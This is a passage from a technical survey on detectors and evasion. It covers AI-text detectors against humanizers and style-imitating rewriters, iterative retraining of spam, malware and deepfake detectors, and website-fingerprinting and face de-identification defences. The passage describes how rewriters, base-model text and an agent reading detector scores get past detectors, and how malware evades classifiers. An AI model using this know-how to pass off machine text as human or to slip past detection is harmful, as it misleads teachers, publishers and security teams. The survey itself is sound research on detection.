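| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.567 | 0.688 | 20% |
| Binoculars | 0.543 | 0.654 | 8% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.435 | 0.661 | 20% |
| RADAR | 0.717 | 0.650 | 5% |

RADAR flagged humanized texts at almost exactly the same rate as human ones, so its flags were worthless at that threshold. It had caught only 4% of the drafts before they were humanized, so the humanizer wasn't the main cause. RADAR's training in 2023 evidently didn't prepare it for human prose rewritten by later language models. Both the source text and the rewriter differed from those in its training, so the test doesn't isolate how well training against one rewriter carries over to another.

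Jev, the most accurate detector in this test, is a general-purpose model that estimates the probability of each possible answer to a question. Wang and colleagues asked it who had produced the text, without training it for the task. But counting every text with a machine probability above 50% as machine-written mislabeled 24% of the human originals.

*DAMAGE* (2025) examines 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and describes a detector trained on humanized text. It reports that the detector catches text from humanizers absent from its training data, with a low false-positive rate, and withstands a rewriter trained to fool it. Two of the paper's authors also wrote the technical report on Pangram, a commercial detector, so an independent test would be valuable. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) cites other experiments in which training a detector on one humanizer improved detection of text from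 unseen ones.

In October 2026, commercial detectors had very mixed results on a public leaderboard that Wang and colleagues analysed. Eleven commercial humanizers each rewrote 33 machine texts, and seven commercial detectors estimated the probability that a human had written each rewrite. The average probability was 0.96 for the most successful humanizer and 0.13 for the least. A detector that generalises to most rewriters can evidently still fail against a particular one, and someone who wants to evade it can use the public leaderboard to choose which humanizer to buy.

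Humanizing can also alter details the user wants to keep. Each tool on the leaderboard changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the texts that contained any. Many of these changes were to quoted phrases, but ten of the eleven tools altered a number or name in at least a fifth of the texts that had one. A changed date may matter more to a company that publishes the text than to a student.

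### Traces of style

Rewriting may leave traces that common detectors don't measure. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) tested StyleDetect, which compares a suspicious text with 100 examples of machine writing. It uses a network trained to give similar lists of numbers to texts by the same author, whatever the topic.

Language models trained to fool Fast-DetectGPT reduced its AUROC on Reddit comments from 0.65 to 0.35. Reversing the detector's scores would bring the AUROC back to 0.65, so the training had inverted the signal rather than removed it. StyleDetect's AUROC on the same texts fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, and it was also 0.96 on texts from models trained to fool StyleDetect itself. Across all the attacks tested, StyleDetect's average AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.70 for Binoculars.

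StyleDetect had an advantage because its 100 examples came from the same language models as the suspicious texts before any attack. But a similar detector that used the same examples to compare meaning averaged only 0.73, so style provided most of the benefit.

Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a rewriter to remove these traces. Given 16 texts by one human author, it learns to rewrite machine text in that person's style. They trained it further against a detector that had learned to recognise its output. It evaded all nine detectors they tried when each had only one text to classify.

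The rewriter's output became detectable again when the researchers judged several texts together. They averaged each detector's scores over a group of texts and reported the result for whichever detector did best. Detection took only five texts on blogs and about 50 on Reddit, whose comments the rewriter had trained on. Chakraborty and colleagues predicted this pattern, which is a strong reason to judge an account or a student over time. But 50 texts is far more than most teachers have from one student, and the test assumes that the rewriter produced every text in the group.

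These detectors had not trained on the rewriter's output either, and one that had might need fewer texts. But newer language models may imitate a person's style better than the 2026 rewriter does. *Beating the Style Detector* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 closed 71% to 75% of the gap between machine writing and an author's own style, while people editing machine drafts by hand closed 24%. In a separate test, an Opus agent could see a detector's score on its draft and try to lower it. Two of five drafts passed as human within 20 attempts, and the scores of the other three were still improving.

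### Text from base models

Developers first train a chatbot's base model to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to answer questions and follow requests. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, often miss text from base models while recognising text from instruction-tuned ones.

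They gave both versions of the language model Llama-3-8B the first sentence of each of 256 human texts and had it write a continuation. The detectors saw only the continuation:

| Version | Probability human, GPTZero | Probability human, Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 30.3% | 17.1% |

No one had designed these continuations to evade detection. When Xu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model further on ordinary web text, its writing regained much of its resemblance to human text. They conclude that the detectors mainly recognise side effects of instruction tuning rather than machine writing in general.

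A base model can't reliably follow a request to write an essay, so Xu and colleagues trained several base models to rewrite text instead. As in MASH, each model learns to turn machine paraphrases back into the human originals, but it gets no feedback from a detector. It then rewrites each text up to ten times. With each pass, GPTZero and Pangram rated the text as more human, but the text lost some of its meaning. In one example, about police officers building a sandcastle, Pangram rated the text 0% human after the first pass and 100% human after the second.

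The method failed with GPT-4.1-nano, which the researchers could train only through OpenAI's service. They suspect that OpenAI's procedure preserves the effects of instruction tuning, but they couldn't check. Plain paraphrasing and StealthRL, a rewriter trained against other detectors, also had little success evading GPTZero and Pangram. Commercial detectors therefore work well against some rewriters, but not against one that writes like a base model.

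This finding is compatible with the evidence that style survives rewriting, because Rivera Soto and colleagues mostly tested text from instruction-tuned models. If instruction tuning produces much of the style that StyleDetect recognises, a base model's text may lack that style. That would also help explain why their rewriter succeeded, since it too learned to turn machine paraphrases into human originals.

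The assumption by Sadasivan and colleagues that AI text is statistically close to human text is most plausible for base models, which are trained directly to match human text. But the results from GPTZero and Pangram don't show that the distance is small, because the detectors were frozen and may have seen few examples of base-model writing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the companies can adapt. The obvious remaining tests are to retrain a detector on base-model text and to give it many texts from the same source. If the retrained detector still failed both tests, the case that little information remains to distinguish the two kinds of text would be much stronger.

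### False accusations

The share of accused writers who are innocent can be much higher than a detector's false-positive rate. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which a language model wrote 100. At the detection rate Shill and Nandi measured, Binoculars would flag 74 of those 100. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would also flag 9 of the 900 human essays, so about 11% of the accused students would be innocent. Now suppose that everyone who used a language model also replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, which reduced the detection rate to 30% in Shill and Nandi's test. The same 9 innocent students would then make up 23% of the accused, so successful evasion makes each accusation less reliable even if the false-positive rate stays the same.

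The real false-positive rate can also be much higher than the one the detector's owner chose. Shill and Nandi set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts, then tested it on other kinds of human text. RADAR flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words and 37% of human texts that a program had translated into another language and back. Some detectors flagged almost every human text containing invisible characters, which can get in through copying and formatting, though removing the characters first solved that problem. Shill and Nandi also cite a 2023 study in which detectors flagged more than 60% of English essays by non-native speakers.

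Detector owners who retrain on rewritten machine text also need to include human text that has gone through translation, grammar correction and similar tools. Otherwise the detector may learn to treat any trace of these tools as evidence that a machine wrote the text.

Rivera Soto and colleagues recommend judging several texts together, partly to reduce false accusations. This should reduce errors that happen by chance, such as those caused by one unusually formulaic essay, but it won't help someone whose normal style resembles a machine's. In their calculation, Chakraborty and colleagues treat each human text as a fresh draw from human writing as a whole, but all of a student's essays come from the same student. If a detector tends to give that student high scores, averaging 20 essays will only make the wrong result look more certain. Comparing new essays with ones the student wrote under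 supervision would be fairer, because it allows for an unusual style.

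## Retraining a detector over many rounds

Most of the experiments so far ended after one round. Gu and colleagues, for example, retrained a text detector on MASH's rewrites but didn't train MASH again to beat the new detector. If both sides kept going, they might reach a point where neither has any reason to change, or keep returning to earlier strategies. The defender in this section is again the side that runs the classifier, which is a spam filter, a malware detector or a detector of AI-generated images.

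### Retraining until no new evasions appear

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, describe a retraining procedure that works with any learning algorithm. For a spam filter, it goes like this:

1. Train the filter on labelled spam and ordinary email.
2. For each original spam email, compute how a spammer would alter it to get past this filter.
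3. Add the altered emails to the training data, labelled as spam, and keep everything already there.
4. Retrain the filter, and repeat from step 2 until no new alterations appear.

In step 2, the filter's owner has to predict what spammers will do. Write O(β, x) for the predicted alteration of spam email x when the filter has weights β, and ℓ for the filter's loss on one email. The owner wants to keep the adversarial risk low, which is the filter's total loss after every spammer has responded to it. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, it is

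L_A(β) = Σ ℓ(β, x) over ordinary email + Σ ℓ(β, O(β, x)) over spam

Li and colleagues prove that when the procedure stops, the loss on the training data is an upper bound on the lowest adversarial risk that any filter of that kind could achieve. It is also an upper bound on the final filter's own adversarial risk. The procedure stops only when the predicted spammer has nothing new to try, so the training data already contain every alteration O(β, x) that the final filter would face. The training loss therefore includes every term of the adversarial risk, plus other terms that can't be negative. A low training loss at the end means the filter must do well against the predicted spammer, but a high one leaves its performance largely uncertain.

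The guarantee holds only if the owner keeps every evasion. Li and colleagues note that the owner loses it by deleting old evasions, or by giving them less weight to restore the balance between spam and ordinary email. The censor in *NetGuise* retrains on a sample of the previous round's traffic, so the guarantee would not apply.

The owner's program also has to predict the spammer's alteration correctly. Computing the best alteration is often infeasible, and a real spammer may find a better one than the program does. Li and colleagues' program changes one feature at a time to make the email look harmless while keeping it close to the original, and it repeats this search from several random starting points. They show that a slightly looser bound holds with high probability if the search rarely misses the best alteration.

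The retraining procedure was tested on emails from the energy company Enron, using the frequencies of 2,000 words. It stopped after 5 to 20 repetitions. The retrained classifiers remained highly accurate however easily the simulated spammer could alter an email, though most of these tests used the same simulated spammer that the classifiers had trained against. The procedure also worked when the classifier's owner had misjudged how hard it was for the spammer to make changes. In a separate test on images of handwritten digits, retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than ordinary ones on unaltered images.

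Li and colleagues also tested retraining against evasion attempts made by people. In an earlier experiment, volunteers had tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. The researchers retrained a filter on a model of how the volunteers behaved, and it caught more of their actual attempts than an ordinary filter did. But the volunteers had made those attempts before the retrained filter existed, so they couldn't adapt to it. Such a test can overstate how strong a filter is, just as testing a disguise against a classifier that is never retrained can overstate how well the disguise works.

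### Predicted evasions and real ones

Malware is a better test of the prediction, because researchers can run an altered file and check that it still does harm. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) used the same retraining procedure on detectors of malicious PDF files. In one version, the predicted evader changed the detector's numerical features directly, without checking whether any working file could have those features. In the other, a program called EvadeML inserted, deleted and swapped parts of real files, ran them to confirm they were still malicious, and kept the ones the detector scored as most harmless.

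Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, made the same comparison for Android apps. Their results for the detector MaMaDroid are in the last row. Each figure is the share of 100 really altered malicious files that the detector caught:

| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on predicted evasions | Retrained on real evasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (PDF) | 16% | 62% | 96% |
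| Hidost (PDF) | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate (PDF) | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| MaMaDroid (Android) | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Many rounds of retraining helped when the detector's owner could train against the real evader. SL2013 needed ten rounds, and EvadeML began to fail substantially only after the sixth. After two rounds, retraining seemed to have little effect.

Training on predicted evasions was much less reliable. It worked perfectly for PDFRate, which uses the content of files, but did nothing for MaMaDroid, which uses the order in which parts of an app call each other. The real attack moved code between parts of the app. The predicted evasions were made by changing features one at a time, and none resembled that attack. Retraining can even make a detector worse. A neural-network version of the detector Drebin caught 61% of apps that hid their permission requests, but only 50% after retraining on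 predicted evasions.

A detector that has settled against one real evader may still fail against another. Tong and colleagues found that detectors retrained on EvadeML's files were fragile against other ways of altering a PDF. In Berger and colleagues' tests, retraining against one attack usually improved detection of others, especially those that altered the same part of the app, but sometimes lowered detection by five to seven points.

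### A cycle with one feature

Even if the owner predicts every evasion correctly, the rounds may never settle. Suppose a classifier has to separate classes A and B using a single number. Each class's numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on +1 for A and −1 for B. The best rule labels positive numbers A and negative numbers B, and is right 84% of the time.

An evader can now shift any input by up to 1.5 in either direction. In each round, the evader makes the best response to the current classifier, starting from the original inputs, and the owner then retrains on the shifted inputs alone:

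| Last move | Average of A | Average of B | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has shifted anything | +1 | −1 | Positive means A | 84% |
| Evader shifts A down and B up | −0.5 | +0.5 | Positive means A | 31% |
| Owner retrains | −0.5 | +0.5 | Negative means A | 69% |
| Evader shifts A up and B down | +2.5 | −2.5 | Negative means A | 0.6% |
| Owner retrains | +2.5 | −2.5 | Positive means A | 99.4% |

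The owner's final rule is the same as the first, so the evader again shifts A down and B up, and the cycle repeats. A researcher could report almost any accuracy from this contest, depending on which round they measured and who moved last.

The evader's 0.6% is a success against the current rule, but responding only to that rule made the classes easier to tell apart than if the evader had done nothing. The total variation distance between them rose from 0.68 to 0.99, so the next classifier can separate them almost perfectly.

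The evader could do better by shifting every input towards the other class by exactly 1 instead of the full 1.5. Both averages would then be 0 and the distributions would be identical, so no classifier could beat 50% accuracy. The classifier's best choice would be to give the feature no weight. These two choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

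*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version for linear classifiers with many features. A feature is called non-robust if the evader can shift it at least as far as the distance between its class average and zero. If the classifier's weight on such a feature is positive in one round, it is zero or negative in the next, and vice versa. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges. An equilibrium still exists, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives non-robust features no weight.

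The cycle also depends on the evader being able to move the classes past each other. Suppose A is spam and B is ordinary email, and only spam moves. The spammer can lower A's average by at most 1.5, to −0.5, which is still above B's average of −1. The filter's owner responds by lowering the cut-off from 0 to −0.75, where the filter is right 60% of the time. The spammer's best move is still the full shift of 1.5, so neither side changes again.

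Keeping all the old data, as Li and colleagues require, would stop the cycle in the table but wouldn't help the owner here. If the owner trains on the original inputs together with the first shifted ones, the best rule is still "positive means A". The evader then makes the same shift again, which adds no new data, so the procedure stops with a classifier that gets 31% of the shifted inputs right. This classifier misclassifies 16% of the original inputs and 69% of the shifted ones, so its total loss is 0.85 per original input. The guarantee still holds, because the lowest possible adversarial risk is below 0.85. But a coin toss would have a risk of only 0.5, so retraining can settle on a classifier that is worse than guessing.

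### Features the evader cannot reverse

A feature is robust if its class averages are too far apart for the evader to reverse. Suppose the example also includes a second number, which averages +2 for A and −2 for B, with the same independent noise. The evader can shift this number by 1.5 as well, but that only brings the averages to +0.5 and −0.5. A classifier that uses this feature alone is right at least 69% of the time, whatever the evader does.

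At equilibrium, the classifier uses only the second of the two numbers. When nobody is evading, its accuracy is 97.7%, only slightly below the 98.7% of the best classifier that uses both.

The robust feature guarantees that a good classifier exists, but alternating retraining doesn't find it. After each shift, the first feature is useful again in reversed form, so the owner gives it weight and the evader reverses it again. With both features, accuracy rises from 35% to 76% when the owner retrains, falls to 8% when the evader responds, and rises to 99.5% at the next retraining. To reach the good classifier, the owner has to stop adjusting to changes in the first feature.

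Balcan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with one robust feature that predicted the correct label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak, non-robust ones. Alternating retraining produced a classifier that was 100% accurate on unaltered inputs and 0% accurate once the evader responded. They also trained a classifier using a loss that accounts for how the evader would respond to its current weights rather than its previous ones. That classifier was 70% accurate both before and after the evader responded.

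The method needs a formula for the evader's best response, which exists for linear classifiers but not for neural networks. Retraining less in each round may be a partial substitute. When Balcan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, alternating training did about as well as their method if the classifier took only one small step per round. With two or three steps, its accuracy against the evader dropped sharply, because it had adapted more completely to shifts that the evader was about to reverse. Another option is to have the evader used in training play a mixture of its past strategies, which reduces cycling according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024).

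Some malware features are robust because the attack depends on them. Tong and colleagues call these conserved features. A malicious PDF that runs a script when opened usually needs an entry that starts the script, but not an author's name. Conserved features don't always best separate malicious files from harmless ones, since harmless files can have them too, so a classifier trained on unaltered files may give them little weight. When the researchers simply prevented the predicted evader from changing conserved features, retraining on its evasions became effective even for the detectors that had needed EvadeML. These detectors also held up against several other real attacks, including ones that hid the conserved features.

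For more complicated systems, nobody can list the robust features in advance, and many rounds of retraining may not find them. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers alternated between training a Go-playing program and training an adversary to find its weaknesses. The ninth adversary could still beat every version of the program.

### An image detector trained against an editor

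Developers keep releasing new image generators, so detectors of AI-generated images face a wider range of changes than a shift in one number. In *SPARED*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a detector over several rounds against a program that edits photographs. The detector is a language model that takes an image, reasons about it in words and answers "real" or "fake". The editing program receives a real photograph and an instruction, such as to add or remove an object.

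The rounds go as follows:

1. The editor, not yet trained to fool anyone, alters a set of real photographs. The detector trains on the originals and the edited versions, with a reward only for the right answer.
2. The researchers freeze the detector and train the editor against it. The editor earns a reward if the detector gets either image in a pair wrong, but only if a separate program judges that the edit followed the instruction.
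3. The trained editor alters the same photographs again, and the detector trains on the new pairs.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat once.

Bao and colleagues then tried several alternatives, all starting from the detector as it stood after step 1. They measured accuracy on two outside collections, DeepfakeJudge-Detect and AnomReason-Deepfake:

| Further training | DeepfakeJudge-Detect | AnomReason-Deepfake |
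|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 85.7% |
| Longer training on the first edits | 74.3% | 88.0% |
| New photographs, untrained editor | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| One round against the trained editor | 76.0% | 87.6% |
| Two rounds against the trained editor | 79.5% | 92.2% |
| One round, no check on the edits | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| One round, real photographs from other sources | 73.2% | 85.2% |

On DeepfakeJudge-Detect, two rounds against the trained editor added 7.4 percentage points, compared with 2.2 from longer training on fixed data. Training on new photographs also added less than the adversarial rounds, even when it ran longer than all of them combined. The evidence for a single round is weaker. On AnomReason-Deepfake, one adversarial round did slightly worse than longer training on the first edits, and the advantage appeared only with the second round.

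The round without a check on the edits harmed the detector. The editor was rewarded only for fooling the detector, so it followed its instructions less often, and its typical edit became 27% smaller. Many of its fakes were therefore almost identical to the originals, and training on these pairs gave the detector little beyond a tendency to call realistic photographs fake. After the round, it caught 95% of fakes but recognised only 38% of real photographs, down from 59%.

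Pairing each fake with its own original also made retraining more effective. One round added 3.9 points on DeepfakeJudge-Detect with pairing, but only 1.1 when the real photographs came from other sources. In that case, the detector could get answers right by learning how the two sources differed, which does not help with photographs from anywhere else.

Even the final detector misclassified about 30% of the real photographs in DeepfakeJudge-Detect as fake, so someone checking news pictures could hardly rely on it alone. Its accuracy was still rising when the last round ended, so we can't tell from this experiment where it would level off.

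Another image detector came much closer to settling. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) adjusted an image generator, Stable Diffusion, until the detector classified its pictures as real, then trained the detector on them. The first round raised average accuracy across seven collections by 14.6 points, but the next two added only 1.3 and 0.7. Cao and colleagues think that later rounds mostly revisit the same kinds of picture, and they recommend stopping after one. They also penalised the generator for departing from the pictures it would otherwise have made, which keeps the images realistic but probably limits how much they can vary. The small gains in later rounds may therefore mean that this generator has stopped producing new kinds of picture, as in Li and colleagues' procedure, and not that the detector can recognise images from other generators.

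### Generators the detector has never seen

Bao and colleagues tested whether their detector's gains carried over to ten families of generator that were not in its training data. In these rounds the detector had trained only on edited photographs, while the test images were entirely synthetic. Its average accuracy rose from 65.7% before the first round to 84.5% after it, then to 90.2% and 92.8%.

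The 27.1-point improvement is large, but most of it came in the first round, before the editor had trained against the detector. That round added 18.8 points, and the two adversarial rounds added the other 8.3. The researchers don't report how much the detector would have gained on these ten generators from training longer on the first round's edits.

In the last round, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 73.1% on images from a generator called Janus but rose for the other nine generators, so the average doesn't show the loss. Bao and colleagues suggest that the editor had stopped producing anything like Janus's images, so the detector was no longer training on similar examples. Adding images from the test collection's own training set raised accuracy on Janus to 84.3%. A detector's owner may therefore need to keep old examples to preserve its earlier abilities, as Li and colleagues' guarantee also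 requires.

A detector that does well on one set of unfamiliar images may still fail on another. *UniGenDet* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained an image generator and a detector inside a single model so that each could learn from the other. In Bao and colleagues' tests, its detector was 99.2% accurate on images from the ten generators but labeled nearly every image in DeepfakeJudge-Detect as fake, including the real ones.

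Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts*, addressed the same problem for AI-generated video. They found that detectors learn to recognise the particular generators in their training data, which is of little use when a new generator appears. In their method, FORGE, an attacker alters the detector's internal representation of a video instead of the video itself. The representation consists of many lists of numbers, each describing a small part of the clip. At each training step, the attacker picks the 10% of lists that reveal most about which generator made the clip and matter least in deciding whether it is real or fake, then changes them to disguise the generator. The detector is trained to give the right answer both with and without the change.

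The two sides thus train together in small steps, much like the encoder and adversary in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. But FORGE's attacker tries to hide the generator's identity, not to make the detector wrong. The detector trained on videos from ten generators, and the researchers tested it on 29 sets of videos that it had not trained on. They report F1, which combines precision and recall:

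| Training method | Average F1, 29 sets |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 85.6% |
| Attacker changes random lists | 86.0% |
| Gradient reversal to hide the generator throughout | 87.3% |
| Attacker ignores which lists matter for detection | 85.5% |
| FORGE | 92.6% |

The gain came from choosing which signs of a particular generator to disturb. Some of them also indicate that a video is fake, so an attacker that disturbs every sign removes evidence the detector needs.

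Eleven of the 29 sets came from relatives of the training generators. On the other 18, FORGE scored 90.5%, compared with 81.9% without an attacker, so the gain extends to new families. Results varied widely, however, and FORGE scored only 67.8% on videos from OpenAI's Sora 2. If real and fake videos were equally common in that test, it missed almost half of the fakes.

All the real videos in these tests came from one collection, which makes the averages harder to trust. A detector could do well partly by learning what that collection looks like. Bao and colleagues prevented this by pairing each fake with its original. Zhou and colleagues compressed real and fake videos from five of the sets in the same way to remove differences in compression, and FORGE still separated them fairly well. But videos from different sources can also differ in subject, lighting and camera work, which compression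 doesn't equalise.

FORGE also did much worse against an evader who responded to it. When Zhou and colleagues used the detector's own gradients to make small changes to its representations of fake videos, so that the videos would pass as real, its F1 fell to 50%. A detector trained without an attacker scored 25%, so FORGE did help, but flagging every video as fake would have scored about 67% if real and fake videos were equally common.

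## Transformations that limit every classifier

The defender is again the side concealing information. A disguise that has beaten many classifiers may still fail against the next one, just as an image detector retrained many times may miss the next generator's pictures. For a few disguises, a proof rules this out by limiting what any classifier could learn from the altered inputs, however often it is retrained. LEACE has such a proof, but only for linear classifiers. The limits in this section apply to every classifier design, provided that certain assumptions hold.

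### Averaging faces

Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003), in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, wanted organisations to be able to share surveillance video without exposing the people in it to face recognition. Their algorithm, k-Same, works on a collection of face pictures:

1. Pick a face at random and find the k − 1 faces most similar to it.
2. Average the k faces, pixel by pixel.
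3. Release k copies of the average in place of the originals, and remove the originals from the collection.
4. Repeat with the faces that remain. When fewer than 2k are left, average them all together.

Suppose k is 3 and each picture has only two pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255:

| Picture | Left pixel | Right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 100 | 60 |
| Bob | 130 | 90 |
| Carol | 130 | 75 |
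| Released for all three | 120 | 75 |

A recogniser that labels the released picture as Alice is right about one copy and wrong about the other two. Training it on averaged faces doesn't help, because the three copies are identical. In general, no recogniser can link a released picture to the right person with a probability above 1/k. The algorithm is public and adds no random noise, but it removes information by giving different people the same output.

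Newton and colleagues also tested common ways of hiding a face. In what they called naive recognition, the attacker compared altered pictures with unaltered ones. In parrot recognition, the attacker copied the alteration, applied it to labelled photographs and trained the recogniser on the results. This was an early version of the retrained classifier. They used Eigenfaces on 200 people, so a random guess would be right 0.5% of the time:

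| Alteration | Naive recognition | Parrot recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Bar over the eyes | 2% | 100% |
| Mask over the eyes and nose | 1% | 100% |
| Pixelation | 99% | 100% |
| Whole face blacked out | 0% | 0% |

The 100% figures are higher than a real attacker could expect, because the labelled collection contained the original of every altered photograph. Newton and colleagues chose this test so that the other weaknesses of face recognition in 2003 wouldn't make an alteration look effective. Even in this test, the recognition rate for k-Same pictures stayed below 1/k.

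The proof assumes that the collection has only one picture of each person. If it has three similar pictures of Alice, k-Same may average them and release a clear picture of her. Gross and Sweeney, in *Towards Real-World Face De-Identification*, tested k-Same on 203 people, each photographed with three expressions, and found recognition accuracy far above 1/k. They also point out that k-Same needs a fixed collection, whereas a street camera keeps recording new people.

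The limit applies only to identification from the face. As Newton and colleagues acknowledge, someone's clothes, behaviour or companions can still identify them. An attacker who works out that a picture combines Alice, Bob and Carol, and knows that Bob and Carol were abroad that day, can be certain that it shows Alice. The police could also investigate all three.

### Making two websites look alike

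Walkie-Talkie applies a similar idea to Tor traffic, with groups of two. It lets only one end of the connection send at a time, which turns a page load into a clean series of bursts. It then pairs each site with a decoy and pads their bursts to match. Suppose site A's bursts are +2, −40, +3, −10 and site B's are +4, −25, +3, −30. A visit to either site becomes

+4, −40, +3, −30

If the two sites are equally popular, an attacker who sees only these bursts can't be right more than 50% of the time.

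*Deep Fingerprinting* (2018), which introduced the DF classifier, reports that DF was 49.7% accurate on 100 sites after training on Walkie-Talkie traffic. Its top-2 accuracy was 98.4%, so it nearly always narrowed the options to the real site and its decoy but could not distinguish them better than chance. The protection therefore fails whenever the attacker can rule out the decoy, for example from the user's language.

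The pairing also has to be symmetric. If visits to A use B as a decoy but visits to B use C, traffic that combines A and B can only come from a visit to A. With asymmetric pairs, DF's accuracy rose to 87.2%. The defence also depends on other users, because their visits provide the cover. In a test of recognising visits to sensitive sites, DF wrongly flagged 76% of other visits when everyone chose decoys as intended. When 10% of users chose the wrong kind of decoy, it wrongly flagged only 23% and caught slightly more of the sensitive visits.

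A simpler version of Walkie-Talkie adds random padding without matching a decoy's bursts, so the 50% limit no longer applies. *WFDefProxy* (2021) tested a working implementation and found that DF still caught 83% of visits to monitored sites.

Even the full version may not hold every attacker to 50%. *Lightening the Load* (Khajavi and Wang, 2025) lists a published result of 93.9% for RF against Walkie-Talkie, but doesn't explain how it could exceed the limit. The limit follows from identical burst sequences, so it doesn't apply if the attacker can measure anything else that differs. RF counts packets in short time slots, so it may use timing differences that remain after the bursts match. Alternatively, the experiment may not have paired sites symmetrically.

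### Sending at a constant rate

Tamaraw, a defence from 2014, leaves an attacker much less to measure. It sends outgoing cells at one fixed rate and incoming cells at another, delaying real cells until their turn and filling empty turns with dummies. BuFLO, an earlier constant-rate defence, can stop when the page has loaded, and Rahman and colleagues explain that this still reveals how much data the page contains. Tamaraw keeps sending until the number of cells in each direction reaches a multiple of a chosen number, L, so an attacker can learn only which multiple each direction reached.

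Take L = 100 and ignore outgoing cells. Pages that need 430, 450 and 480 incoming cells all end at 500, while a page that needs 510 ends at 600. If the four pages are equally popular and never change length, the best attacker has to guess among three pages after seeing 500 cells but can name the fourth with certainty after seeing 600. The attacker's accuracy is

¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = 50%

In general, the attacker does best by guessing the most common page at each length. A larger L puts more pages at the same length but requires more padding. The 50% is an average, and the page that ends up at length 600 has no protection.

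*Deep Fingerprinting* reports that, in tests on 95 sites, the most accurate of six retrained attacks was right 16.8% of the time against Tamaraw. The defence added 328% to traffic and 242% to loading times, which the paper describes as impractical for Tor.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone has broken Tamaraw. Khajavi and Wang say nobody has, and the highest attack accuracy they list is 25.3%. But Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage*, say that attacks using timing have broken it. Khajavi and Wang's account is more convincing, because Tamaraw fixes the time between cells, and that accuracy is compatible with a defence that reveals only lengths. Still, an estimated limit can be wrong. Cherubin found that an older method estimated a minimum error of 91% against Tamaraw, but a real attack on the same data had an error of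 only 86.6%.

### Adapting the rate to the page

A rate that suits one page can waste a lot of traffic on another. Khajavi and Wang's Adaptive Tamaraw tries to reduce the waste while keeping a calculated limit on accuracy:

1. Before anyone uses the defence, a program sorts each page's recordings into recurring patterns, since advertisements and other changing content can make the same page load in several ways.
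2. The program groups at least k patterns, mostly from different pages, into what the researchers call an anonymity set, and chooses cheaper sending rates for each set.
3. When a user loads a page, the defence starts at Tamaraw's ordinary rates.
4. A classifier inside the defence guesses which set the page load belongs to, and the defence switches to that set's rates at a time fixed in advance for the set.

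An attacker who notes the timing of the switch and the new rates can identify the set about 96% of the time. The calculation therefore assumes that the attacker already knows the set and guesses its most common page at each length.

The table shows the resulting limits on accuracy for 95 sites, averaged over 33 choices of the starting rates. The costs are also averages, with ordinary Tamaraw first:

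| Setting | Limit on accuracy | Added traffic | Added loading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, L = 100 | About 75% | 158%, 136% | 83%, 68% |
| k = 7, L = 100 | 45% | 158%, 144% | 83%, 74% |
| k = 30, L = 1,000 | Below 17% | 258%, 248% | 199%, 150% |

Khajavi and Wang emphasise a saving of 99 percentage points in traffic and loading time combined, which comes from k = 2 and L = 1,000. At k = 30, the same calculation gives a saving of 59 points, so the largest saving and the strongest protection come from different settings.

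They also trained four attacks on the defended traffic, using k = 7, L = 100 and four choices of starting rates. The calculated limits were between 35% and 43%, and RF, the best attack, came within two to five points of the limit each time. A better classifier could therefore improve only slightly on RF's results on these recordings.

But the limit comes from counting recordings in a dataset. If a page later grows until no other page shares its length, the attacker can beat the old limit on that page. The savings also depend on knowing the pages in advance. With extra loading time capped at 10%, ordinary Tamaraw added 279% to the traffic, while the adaptive version added 227% for pages it had trained on and 277% for pages it hadn't.

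### Estimating the limit from data

For most defences, nobody can list everything an attacker could still measure. Cherubin therefore estimates the lowest possible error from the mistakes of a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new recording the label of the most similar recording in its training data.

The toy case of authors A and B shows why this works. Of the texts that contain "moreover", 80% are by A. The best classifier labels them all A and is wrong 20% of the time. With plenty of training data, the nearest neighbour of such a text is another text with "moreover", which is also by A 80% of the time. The classifier is wrong whenever the two texts have different authors, which happens with probability

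0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

The same holds for texts without the word, with the authors swapped. With unlimited data, the nearest-neighbour error is never more than twice the lowest possible error, and Cherubin uses a more exact version of this rule, proved by Cover and Hart in 1967. For m classes, it gives

lowest possible error ≥ ((m − 1)/m) × (1 − √(1 − (m/(m − 1)) × nearest-neighbour error))

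For the two authors, this is ½ × (1 − √(1 − 0.64)) = 20%, which is exactly right. Now suppose there are 100 websites and the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong 90% of the time. The formula gives

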